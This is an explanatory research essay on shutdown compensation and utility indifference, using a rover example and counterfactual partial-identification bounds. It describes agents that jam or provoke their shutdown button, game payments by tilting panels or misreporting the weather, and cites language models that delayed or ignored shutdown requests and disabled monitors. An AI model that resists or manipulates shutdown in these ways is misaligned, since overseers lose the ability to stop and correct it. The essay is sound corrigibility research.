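# Partial identification bounds on counterfactual shutdown compensation

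## Shutdown buttons, compensation and counterfactuals

Shutdown compensation is extra utility that an artificial agent receives when someone presses its shutdown button, set so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the press. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gave an early formal version. People usually explain the idea as giving the agent the utility it would have received if nobody had pressed the button. When outcomes depend on chance, this can mean either the average over all the ways the run might have continued or the utility this particular run would have produced. Enough trials with the button left alone will reveal the average but not the second quantity, which depends on how chance events in the stopped run relate to those in the run that would have continued. Nobody ever observes both. The data do confine the second quantity to a range, so statisticians call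 it partially identified. The practical question is how much compensation a designer should give when only that range is known.

### Why an agent would interfere with its button

Most agents in this literature are expected utility maximisers. They assign a number (a utility) to every outcome and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what utility function would make such an agent behave well when it has a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, to build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal task. This is the shutdown problem, and they had no solution that met every condition.

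Suppose a solar-powered rover does survey work that earns it 6 units of utility on average if it continues, and it gets a fixed payoff c if its operators shut it down. If the rover does nothing to influence the operators, they press the shutdown button with probability 1/2, so its expected utility is 3 + c/2.

Suppose the rover can jam the button by giving up 1 unit of survey work. Jamming yields 5 for certain, which is more than 3 + c/2 whenever c is below 4. If the designers overlooked the shutdown payoff and left it at 0, the rover compares 5 with 3 and jams. A high payoff can instead lead the rover to seek shutdown. Suppose it can drive erratically in view of its operators, which raises the chance of a press to 3/4 and loses 1 unit of survey work if they let it continue. The expected payoff is then 3c/4 + 5/4, which is more than the rover expects from driving normally whenever c is above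 7.

Soares and colleagues proved that for any action that gives up some task utility to make a press less likely, there is a threshold shutdown payoff below which the agent takes the action. Similarly, for any action that gives up utility to make a press more likely, there is a threshold above which the agent takes it. In the example, any payoff between 4 and 7 keeps the rover from using either trick, but only because each trick gives up a full unit of utility. If each gave up x units instead, the thresholds would be 6 − 2x and 6 + x, which both approach 6 as x approaches 0. A capable agent may find ways to interfere that give up very little utility, so the safe payoff is the one that equals the expected return from continuing.

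At that payoff the motive disappears. Both branches are worth the same, so shifting probability between them gains nothing and wastes any resources the agent uses to do it. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an explanatory post on the 2015 paper, illustrates this with a casino game. A coin toss decides which of two boxes a gambler gets, and each holds $100. The house offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75% if the gambler lets it remove $10 from the blue one. The expected winnings would fall from $100 to $97.50, so the gambler should decline.

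Researchers disagree about how much these results matter for real systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which reaches a similar result from six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. Thorstad accepts the theorem but questions how widely it applies. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button, but an agent that respected human wishes would care once people had asked it to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could be dangerous. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. This seems right,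 but compensation is meant for agents whose goals turned out wrong, and a designer can't count on such an agent to respect anyone's wishes.

Failure to shut down is already a practical problem, because current systems sometimes carry on after an instruction to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of coding and computer work and gave seven recent language models a way to check that each request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers. The highest overall rate for a single model in any setting was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. When the models had no way to check the source, Qwen's rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%. Some models confirmed that a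 request was genuine and still put it off, citing unfinished work. The study measures how often models ignore an instruction, and none of them is an explicit utility maximiser, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would accept a loss to change the odds of a shutdown button being pressed.

### Armstrong's payment and its later form

Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a strong incentive to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, which could be done without understanding its utility function.

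Let u be that utility function, and let X be a chance event with two outcomes, where X = 1 sets off the explosives (or, in the present setting, shuts the agent down). Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Each group E then splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the expected utility within each part. The new utility function v leaves the worlds in E₀ alone and changes the worlds in E₁:

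$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) \quad \text{for } \omega \in E_1$$

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), which is also the average of v over E₀. So whatever has happened so far, the agent expects the same utility from either outcome of X.

The formula adds the same correction to every shutdown world in a group, which makes their average match that of the continuing worlds but preserves the differences between them. Suppose the rover's shutdown worlds are worth 1 if it parks in sunlight and −1 if it parks in shade, with equal chances. Their average is 0 and the continuing worlds average 6, so the correction is 6 and the two shutdown values become 7 and 5. The correction depends on what happens before the shutdown, not after it. If the rover comes across a rich site and its expected return from continuing rises to 9, the correction rises too. Soares and colleagues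 explain that this adjustment is necessary because an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery would have a reason to resist shutdown if the correction stayed the same.

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant. (The other reason was that if the agent became certain that X = 0 could not happen, the formula would ask for an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.) A button under a human finger is less well behaved, since the agent's own conduct affects the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, adapted the method to that case. Their agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N for its task and a shutdown utility function U_S that rewards shutting down. Without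 a press its utility is U_N. After a press it is U_S + f(a₁), where

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term of f compensates the agent for what it expected from its task, which removes its motive to prevent a press. The second subtracts what the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its motive to cause one. After a press, f is a constant, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down. Before the press, both branches are worth E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The agent therefore picks whichever action is best for its task on the supposition that no press will come, and it will not give up any task utility to change the odds of a press. For a rover that expects 6 from its task and 0 after shutdown, f is 6 − 0 = 6. Even exact compensation leaves some faults in place; for example, the agent has no reason to keep its button working. Soares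 and colleagues suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix another of these faults, but left the matter to future work.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extended the approach to agents that switch from one reward function to another partway through a run. They describe their corrective rewards as "compensating the agent for all the R rewards it would have received" without the change. This can be read as referring to the particular run, but their formula uses the expected future reward given the history so far, which is an average over runs with the same past. The average is enough to remove the agent's motive in advance, so the difference has caused no problems in that work. It matters when the compensation has to fit the particular run.

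No trained system that uses this kind of compensation has turned up in work from 2025 and 2026. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes the closest method. It lets the agent refuse updates to its goal at no cost, and counts shutdown as one such update. It then rewards every action with the value the action would be predicted to have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way mostly headed for their target and accepted shutdown on the way, which agents trained with the other methods almost never did. Hudson tested language models only by describing the goal in the prompt, which reduced how often they disabled a monitor that could shut them down, from 73% to 1%. The agent receives the reward when it selects an action, before the action has any consequences, so the reward is a prediction and can't depend on anything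 learned after a shutdown.

Other agents are trained without compensation. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose at random between shorter and longer ones. The October 2026 revision, which has the same title, reports that this lowered the share of answers in which four language models paid to influence their shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although the share stayed above 65% in all four. It mentions Armstrong's correcting term among the proposed solutions, but names only three other approaches as having experimental support.

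### Predicting an effect and asking what would have happened

The structural causal model is the standard tool for working out what would have happened. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a version for shutdown problems. The model has variables such as the button, the rover's return and the reading on a meter. Each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of exogenous noise, meaning unobserved chance inputs from outside the model. All the randomness comes from a probability distribution over this noise. Together, the noise and the agent's policy determine the value of every variable.

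An intervention on a variable V, written do(V = v), replaces V's function with the constant v and leaves the other functions as they were. Predicting the effect of an action means running the altered model over all settings of the noise and weighting each result by its probability. A counterfactual question is about a run that has already taken place. To answer it, one keeps only the noise settings that agree with what actually happened, rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one, and runs the altered model on those settings alone. In symbols, let Y be what someone observed, let W be the variable of interest, let W_{V=v}(ε) be the value W takes under the intervention when the noise is ε, and let Y(ε) be the value Y takes without it. Then

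$$P(W_{V=v}=w,\; Y=y) \;=\; \sum_{\epsilon:\; W_{V=v}(\epsilon)=w,\; Y(\epsilon)=y} P(\epsilon)$$

and dividing by P(Y = y) gives the probability that W would have been w, given that Y was in fact y.

The two questions can have very different answers. Say someone declines a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. The predicted effect of taking such a bet is a win half the time. Counterfactually, the bet would certainly have won on this toss, provided that betting doesn't affect how the coin falls. This case is easy because the observer sees the relevant noise directly, as the result of the toss. Often the observer sees only some consequence of the noise, and can't tell how far the same noise would have determined the outcome under the other choice.

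Experiments help with the first kind of question. An operator can press the button on a random half of a thousand runs and compare them with the rest. But each run goes only one way, so the experiment never shows both outcomes for the same run. A quantity is identified if every structural causal model that fits everything the data could reveal gives it the same value. It is partially identified if those models give different values, but all within a range set by the data. These differences would remain however many runs the operator added. Similarly, if one poll finds that 60% of households own a cat and another finds that 70% own a dog, then between 30% and 60% own both, and repeating the two polls will never narrow that range. Narrowing it requires asking the same households about both animals, but no experiment can observe both branches of the same run.

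The literature on bounds of this kind and the literature on shutdown compensation have developed separately, with some overlap. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, cites Armstrong and O'Rourke as well as a 1994 paper by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl on the probabilities of counterfactuals. There is no known published bound on shutdown compensation, so one would have to be derived from the general theory.

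### The rover and its charge meter

The rover's continuation return is the total utility it would collect on its normal task without a press. This return is either 10 or 2, each with probability 1/2, which gives the average of 6. If the operators shut the rover down, it earns 0, and its charge meter then reads high or low, again with probability 1/2 each. This reading is the post-press record, meaning whatever people observe after the press. No run shows both the continuation return and the post-press record, because the rover either continues or shuts down.

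As a structural causal model, the rover has a button, a continuation return G and a shutdown reading M. The exogenous noise covers dust on the panels, passing cloud, the condition of the battery and any quirks of the meter. One function turns the noise into a return if the rover continues, and another turns the same noise into a reading if it stops. Repeated trials establish that

$$P(G=10)=P(G=2)=\tfrac12, \qquad P(M=\text{high})=P(M=\text{low})=\tfrac12$$

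and they establish nothing about how often a high reading goes with a return of 10.

Suppose the operators press the button and the meter reads low. Dust may have covered the panels, in which case the rover would have earned only 2, or the low reading may have a cause that has no bearing on survey work. Average compensation is 6 in either case because it depends only on the history up to the press. Trajectory-level compensation would also depend on the reading, so the designer would have to know what a low reading implies about the return the rover would have earned if the button had not been pressed.

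## Paying the average or paying for the particular run

Average and trajectory-level compensation differ in what the payer takes into account. Let h be the history up to the press, G the continuation return and M the post-press record. Average compensation is

$$C_{\text{avg}}(h) = E[G \mid h]$$

and trajectory-level compensation, after a press followed by the record m, is

$$C_{\text{traj}}(h,m) = E_{\mathcal M}[G \mid h,\ \text{press},\ M=m]$$

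where 𝓜 is a structural causal model. If the agent gets some utility from shutting down, the payer subtracts the expected amount in both cases. The rover gets none, so that term drops out.

Only the second formula needs a model, to link a reading from a run that stopped to a return from a run that continued. If high readings always go with returns of 10, the payment is 10 after a high reading and 2 after a low one. If high readings always go with returns of 2, the two payments swap. If the reading is unrelated to the return, the payment is 6 either way. All three models fit the rover's data.

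### The corrective reward is an average

The corrective reward of Armstrong and O'Rourke is average compensation in a more general setting. Write R for the reward function their agent starts with and R′ for the one it switches to after time t. Just after the change it receives

$$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[R \mid h_{t+1}] \;-\; E_{\pi_A}[R' \mid h_{t+1}]$$

The first term is the total reward the agent could expect under R if it followed the best policy for R from then on. The second is what it expects under R′, given its own policy π_A. Each is an average over all the ways the run could continue from the same history h_{t+1}, so neither depends on what actually happens later. If R rewards the normal task and R′ rewards shutting down, the first term is the expected continuation return and the second is the expected utility of shutdown.

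Their running example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses a point for asking to see identification or for a mistake that a human inspector catches, and gains a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Without a correction, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per guest on average, against about 0.50 if it judges ages as well as it can. The corrective reward subtracts the point the robot expects to make from each guest who arrives at the bar with a wristband, so extra wristbands gain it nothing. The robot still sells drinks because its actions at the bar can't change the correction.

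The proof that this works in general also relies on averaging. At any time before the change, the expected reward under R′ cancels against the expected value of the term that subtracts it, leaving the reward the agent could expect under R from the best policy. The agent therefore acts as though it would pursue R for the whole run. Carey and Everitt also write compensation for shutdown as a difference between two conditional expectations, neither of which conditions on a later record.

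### Why the payments average out

Compensation for a particular run depends on which compatible model the payer uses, but the average compensation doesn't, as long as whether someone presses the button is independent, given the history, of the noise that determines later events. This assumption holds if operators press at random, but it may fail if they press because of a storm that the history doesn't record. If it fails, the average is uncertain too.

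Write ε for a setting of the exogenous noise and G(ε) for the continuation return it produces. The average payment over all the readings that could follow a press is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_m P(m \mid h,\text{press})\, C_{\text{traj}}(h,m)
&= \sum_m P(m \mid h,\text{press}) \sum_{\epsilon} G(\epsilon)\, P(\epsilon \mid h,\text{press},m)\\
&= \sum_{\epsilon} G(\epsilon)\, P(\epsilon \mid h,\text{press})\\
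&= \sum_{\epsilon} G(\epsilon)\, P(\epsilon \mid h) \;=\; E[G \mid h]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line writes out the expectation in the definition of the payment. The second sums over the readings, which removes them. The third uses the assumption that the press is independent of the noise. The result is average compensation, which the data determine, so any compatible model must match it. In the rover's case, the three models above give (10 + 2)/2, (2 + 10)/2 and 6, all equal to 6.

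Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, proved a general form of this identity. They wanted to train agents on recorded episodes by inferring the noise behind each episode and replaying it with different actions. The method is still in use, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a way to evaluate policies. Averaged over the recorded episodes, the replays give the same distribution of outcomes as a fresh simulation of the new actions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved a version that holds the first observation fixed, which is closer to fixing the history before a press. They also noted that models with identical predictions can divide the same average differently among individual episodes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*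 (2025) contains a similar proof for the actions of language models.

The identity holds only if the payer uses one model throughout and that model gets the frequency of the readings right. If the payer pays 10 for a high reading and 2 for a low one, believing they are equally common, but three quarters of readings are high, the average payment is 8 instead of 6. A payer who wanted to be generous might also switch models, choosing whichever compatible one gives the larger payment for the reading at hand. They would pay 10 after a high reading, on the theory that high readings go with high returns, and 10 after a low reading, on the opposite theory. Each payment is defensible on its own, but the average is 10, so the rover would put effort into getting itself shut down.

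If the payer avoids both mistakes, an agent with no hidden information has no reason to care which compatible model the payer uses. Before any press, the agent knows only the history, so it expects 6 whether or not someone presses the button.

Legal scholars have made the same point about damages. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, compared a court that always awards the average harm for a type of accident with one that spends money to measure the harm in each case. A careless driver can't foresee who will get hurt or how badly, and so expects to pay the same amount in either court. The extra accuracy therefore doesn't change how carefully the driver drives. Kaplow and Shavell (1996) had already concluded, in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, that accuracy can't influence people to the extent that they don't know, when they act, what harm they might cause.

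### What the agent does after the press

A rover that has stopped may still be able to influence its meter, for example by tilting its panels towards the sun. Suppose the payer believes high readings go with returns of 10, and always pays 10 for a high reading and 2 for a low one. The rover can tilt its panels to get a high reading every time and collect 10.

The price list is wrong because it ignores the tilt. Trajectory-level compensation is an expectation given everything in the record, and the record should include the tilt. If tilted panels always produce a high reading, that reading gives no information about what the rover would have earned, and the right payment is 6. As long as the payer sees what the rover did and allows for it correctly, the payments average 6 however the rover behaves. The noise had already determined the continuation return before the rover moved its panels,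 so the rover can affect how good the evidence about that return is, but not what the payer will conclude on average.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proves a result of this kind for agents that learn what they should be rewarded for. If the learning consists of finding out facts about the environment, no policy can shift its expected result. The paper also shows that a fixed average doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance of being rewarded for a White win stays at 1/2, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Shutdown compensation avoids this problem because the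 agent receives an amount of utility and has no further goal to pursue with it.

### Settlement, audit and risk

The identity removes the most obvious reason to fit compensation to the particular run, but there are others. For example, if the compensation is transferable, such as computing time for the agent's later work, the operators may want to make up afterward for the loss this shutdown caused. That may be a good aim, but it doesn't affect the incentives of an agent that couldn't foresee the loss.

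Average compensation is also easy to audit, because the auditor can compare what the operators paid with what similar runs earned when nobody pressed the button. An auditor can't check an individual trajectory-level payment this way, because two payers can defend different amounts using different models that fit the same records. Oberst and Sontag wanted to use estimates of this kind more modestly, to find the patients for whom a computer's treatment plan would have made the most difference, so that doctors could review their charts. Operators could similarly use trajectory-level estimates to decide which shutdowns to investigate, without basing any payment on them.

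A later reading does affect incentives if the rover can still undo the shutdown. Suppose a high reading means that a restarted rover would earn 9. If restarting forfeits a payment of only 6, the rover still has a motive to restart. This motive depends on what the rover would earn by restarting now, which operators can measure by restarting a random selection of stopped rovers. They don't need to know what the rover would have earned if it had never stopped.

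Another possible reason is risk. A flat payment is certain, while the return it replaces is a gamble between 10 and 2. If the payment is in units of utility, this makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, which compares options only by their average utility. Suppose instead that the payment is in survey points and the rover's utility is the square root of its points. Continuing gives it an average utility of (√10 + √2)/2, or about 2.29, the same as 5.24 points for certain. A flat payment of six points would therefore be too much, and the rover would seek shutdown.

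It might seem that the payment should then vary from run to run as the return would have done. But 5.24 points for certain makes the rover indifferent, and so does a coin toss between 10 and 2. In general, if w(x) is the utility of x points, the payer needs a payment c such that

$$w(c) = E[w(G) \mid h]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of returns, which operators can learn from runs where they leave the button alone. Trajectory-level compensation can make matters worse. It averages 6 points under every compatible model, but the average of its square root depends on how closely the reading follows the return. If the reading carries no information about the return, the rover gets 6 points every time, which is too much. The pairing would matter in its own right only to an agent with more unusual preferences, such as one that regretted every case in which its compensation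 fell short of the return from that same run had it continued.

### When the agent knows more than the payer

Hidden information is the strongest reason for basing the payment on the particular run. The argument so far has assumed that the agent and the payer see the same history, which is doubtful for a capable agent with many sensors. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that almost all earlier theory about shutdown assumed that humans observe everything relevant. They study an assistant that needs no compensation because it shares its user's goals completely, and show that private information can still make bypassing the off switch its best option.

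In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code that would delete the files is legacy or modern. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 and 5. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair average 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, so bypassing the switch helps the user here. An agent whose goals differ from its operators' could also use private information to bypass the switch, but for its own ends.

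Suppose the rover can see the weather and the payer can't. The rover would earn 10 by continuing in good weather and 2 in bad weather. The payer knows only that the two are equally likely, so it pays 6, the average, in either case. The payment error is −4 in good weather, so the rover resists shutdown, and +4 in bad weather, so it seeks shutdown.

The tricks from the earlier example become worthwhile once the rover knows the weather. Jamming the button still loses 1 unit of survey work, so a rover that doesn't know the weather is better off leaving it alone. In good weather, a rover that knows the weather has an expected utility of (10 + 6)/2 = 8 if it leaves the button alone, since the button is pressed half the time, and 9 if it jams the button. In bad weather, it can drive erratically, which raises the chance of a press to 3/4 and loses 1 unit if the rover continues. This raises its expected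 utility from (2 + 6)/2 = 4 to ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 1 = 4.75. The payment is still correct on average across the two kinds of weather, but the rover now influences which runs end in shutdown.

Armstrong covered part of this in 2010. A correction based on a coarse grouping of histories still balances over the whole group, as long as the event that triggers it is independent of everything before it. An agent that later learns to tell the histories apart needs a separate correction for each. The flat payment of 6 is the coarse correction, and a rover that can influence the button according to the weather violates the independence condition. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the designer to calculate the corrective reward with the agent's own probabilities when these differ from the true ones, which is difficult if the agent knows things the designer doesn't. Asking the rover about the weather wouldn't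 solve this, because if a report of good weather brings a payment of 10, the rover will always report good weather.

The charge meter looks more promising, because the payer can read it directly. Suppose the payer gives 10 after a high reading and 2 after a low one. The table shows the payment error in each kind of weather.

| Payment | Reading and return | Error in good weather | Error in bad weather |
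|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every time | Any relation | −4 | +4 |
| 10 if high, 2 if low | Always move together | 0 | 0 |
| 10 if high, 2 if low | Unrelated | −4 | +4 |
| 10 if high, 2 if low | Always move oppositely | −8 | +8 |

If the reading and the return move together, the payment removes the rover's motive in both kinds of weather. If they move in opposite directions, a rover in good weather gets 2 instead of the 10 it would have earned, and the error is twice as large as with the flat payment. Let q be the probability that the reading matches the weather (high in good weather, low in bad). The size of the error is then 8(1 − q) on average, so the meter improves on the flat payment only if q is above 1/2. The payer's data are compatible with any value of q from 0 to 1.

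Hidden information also weakens the earlier result about behaviour after the press. Suppose the meter follows the weather and the payer knows it. A rover that has stopped in bad weather expects a low reading and a payment of 2. If it tilts its panels so that the reading gives no information about the weather, a payer who infers nothing from the tilt will pay 6. To prevent this, the payer would have to treat the tilt as evidence of bad weather.

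The rover may even seek out information to exploit. Kaplow considers people who must pay to find out how much harm they would do. If courts award average damages, nobody has a reason to pay for this information, whereas exact damages give some people a reason to do so. Shutdown compensation has the opposite effect. Under a flat payment of 6, a rover that could control its button freely would continue in good weather and shut down in bad, earning (10 + 6)/2 = 8 on average. It would give up as much as 2 units of survey work to learn the weather. If the payment matched the return exactly, the rover would gain nothing from knowing the weather when controlling the button. The two cases differ because the driver's gain from driving doesn't depend on the harm, while the rover's gain from continuing depends directly on the weather.

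Economists have studied how to pay someone with private information when a related signal becomes public later. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, asked when such a signal lets a buyer do as well as if the buyer had known the seller's costs from the start. This can work for the rover even with an unreliable signal. Suppose the reading matches the weather three times in four. The trajectory-level payments are 8 after a high reading and 4 after a low one, which reduces the error only from 4 to 3. But if the payer gives 14 after a high reading and −2 after a low one, the rover expects ¾ × 14 − ¼ × 2 = 10 in good weather and ¼ × 14 − ¾ × 2 = 2 in bad weather, which is exactly right in both. A human seller might be unable to cover the negative payment, and *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* deals with sellers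 whose liability is limited. The larger difficulty for shutdown is that the payer must know how often the reading matches. If it matches only one time in four, the same payments give the rover an expected 2 in good weather and 10 in bad, an error of 8 in each case.

A better remedy is to find a record that the press doesn't affect. Suppose a satellite photographs the clouds over the rover whether or not it stops. In trials with randomly timed presses, operators can look up what continuing rovers earned under a clear sky and pay that amount to a rover that stopped under one. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) proves the general result for agents that learn from hindsight. If a later record is independent of the action given the situation beforehand, ordinary data identify the expected return under another action given that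 record. This also assumes that the independence reflects the causal structure and isn't a coincidence. For example, a meter could show high readings equally often in stopped and continuing runs but respond to different causes in each.

A record that is nearly independent of the agent's choice may not be enough. In one of their experiments, an agent tried to match a number it was shown, then received feedback that mixed its choice with random noise. Their method tried to extract only the noise from the feedback. When there was very little noise, the method performed worse than usual because traces of the agent's choice leaked into the extracted record, and the agent attributed to luck some of what it had caused. A satellite photograph would avoid this problem, but the charge meter can't replace it because a rover that keeps working never produces a shutdown reading.

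## Why no amount of data settles the counterfactual

The charge meter would be a good guide to payment if operators knew how its readings relate to the returns that stopped rovers would have earned. No number of trials can reveal this relationship, and *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) explains why with an example about two partygoers.

When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes 90% of the time, and when she stays home, he stays home 90% of the time. Tonight they both stayed home. What is the probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had?

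The answer depends on why Bob sometimes breaks the pattern. Perhaps he occasionally can't make it, because he is ill or has a paper to finish. Then he would have come with a probability of 90%. But perhaps he breaks the pattern only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the exact opposite of what she does. An angry Bob would have gone to tonight's party, because Ann stayed away. He didn't go, so he isn't angry, and he would certainly have come with her. Both explanations produce the same attendance records. (The 90% assumes that Bob's absence tonight is no evidence that he is ill. If illness keeps him at home whatever Ann does, his absence makes illness slightly more likely, and the answer falls to 8/9, or about 89%.)

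On any given night, Bob is disposed to go regardless of what Ann does, stay home regardless, copy her, or do the opposite. The records show that "go regardless" and "copy" add up to 90%, and that "go regardless" and "opposite" add up to 10%. All four must add up to 100%. These three equations leave one of the four unknowns undetermined, however many parties the records cover.

### Three models of the rover

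The rover's data likewise leave one unknown undetermined. Two unobserved fair coin tosses, U and V, can supply the exogenous noise for all three earlier models of how readings relate to returns. In each model, a rover that continues earns 10 if U lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. The models differ only in the function that produces the meter reading after a press.

| Model | Meter reads high when | P(G = 10) | P(M = high) | P(G = 10 and M = high) | Payment after high | Payment after low |
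|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | U is heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 2 |
| Opposite | U is tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Independent | V is heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the operators toss another fair coin to decide whether to press the button. Each run then adds one line to their records, which gives either a return or a reading. A line such as "not pressed, return 10" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in all three models, and so does every other possible line. Any particular set of records from n runs therefore has the same probability, (1/4)ⁿ, under each model. By Bayes' rule,

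$$\frac{P(\text{together}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{opposite}\mid \text{data})} = \frac{(1/4)^n}{(1/4)^n}\cdot\frac{P(\text{together})}{P(\text{opposite})} = \frac{P(\text{together})}{P(\text{opposite})}$$

An operator who initially thinks the first model is three times as likely as the second will still think so after a million runs, because the runs provide no evidence about the pairing.

Infinitely many other models also fit the data. Let p be the probability that the return would be 10 and the reading high. A return of 10 and a high reading each have probability 1/2, so a return of 10 with a low reading has probability 1/2 − p, a return of 2 with a high reading also has probability 1/2 − p, and a return of 2 with a low reading has probability p. Any value of p from 0 to 1/2 fits the data.

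Stopping a rover briefly, taking a reading and letting it carry on pairs the reading with the return from an interrupted run. This would be enough if the pause made no difference to the return, but operators can't confirm that by checking that paused rovers earn 10 as often as undisturbed ones. The check compares only the two distributions, so a pause that turned every 10 into a 2 and every 2 into a 10 would pass it. Running two rovers side by side and stopping one doesn't work either, because they have the same weather but different dust on their panels.

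### What experiments leave open in general

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish questions about seeing (how often do people who take a drug recover?), doing (how many would recover if doctors gave it to everyone?) and imagining (would this patient, who took the drug and died, have survived without it?). In their causal hierarchy theorem, they proved that for almost all structural causal models with finitely many variables and values, answering every question about doing still leaves some questions about imagining undetermined. "Almost all" means that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

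One of their examples closely resembles the rover. In a randomised trial, half the patients recover with the treatment and half recover without it. In one model, the treatment does nothing. In the other, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Suppose a patient took the treatment and died. The probability that this patient would have recovered without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, and no trial can distinguish the two models.

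Some exceptions to the theorem matter here. If one variable copies another, experiments settle everything about the pair. If the history up to the press already determines the continuation return, all compatible models give the same payment. Such cases have zero probability under a smooth distribution, but they can still arise in practice because engineers build deterministic systems on purpose.

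The theorem still allows data to settle some counterfactuals. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) gives a procedure for deciding which ones experiments can settle, given a causal diagram. For a treatment that people either get or don't, experiments can reveal how those who got it would have fared, on average, without it. But without added assumptions, even every possible experiment wouldn't reveal the joint distribution of the same person's outcomes with and without it. Trajectory-level compensation depends on such a joint distribution, of the return without a press and the reading with one. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), a guide to choosing experiments by cost and by how much they narrow the bounds, lists such a joint probability among the candidates but labels it an assumption, because no trial can measure it.

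Researchers can, however, sample some counterfactual distributions by physical experiment, and *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) identifies which ones. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains, an experimenter can sometimes change the value that one part of a system receives while other parts still receive the original. For the rover, this would mean sending "pressed" to the meter and "not pressed" to the wheels, which would reveal the pairing if the meter responded only to the button's signal. But the reading that matters comes from the battery of a rover that has stopped, and no rewiring will produce that reading in a rover that is still driving.

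If the operators of an agent in a computer game store the random seed, however, they can rerun the same episode with and without a press of the shutdown button and see both outcomes, because the program and the seed determine the result of each run.

### Chance at every step

The rover example has a single chance event in each branch, but most agents face a long series of them. Oberst and Sontag showed that the ambiguity arises within each step, even if we know every transition probability exactly.

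In their example, one action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A second action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One can simulate either action by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per state, with lengths equal to the probabilities, then drawing a number uniformly from the interval and seeing which segment it falls in. The order of the segments doesn't affect the probabilities.

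Suppose someone took the first action and ended up in state 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number drawn was between 0.25 and 0.5. That stretch belongs to state 3 under the second action, so the second action would have led to state 3. If state 4 comes before state 3, the second action would have led to state 4 instead. Let the first action be shutting down and the second continuing, and suppose that state 3 leads to a return of 10 and state 4 to a return of 2. The right payment is then either 10 or 2, depending on the order of the segments, which cannot be determined from the data.

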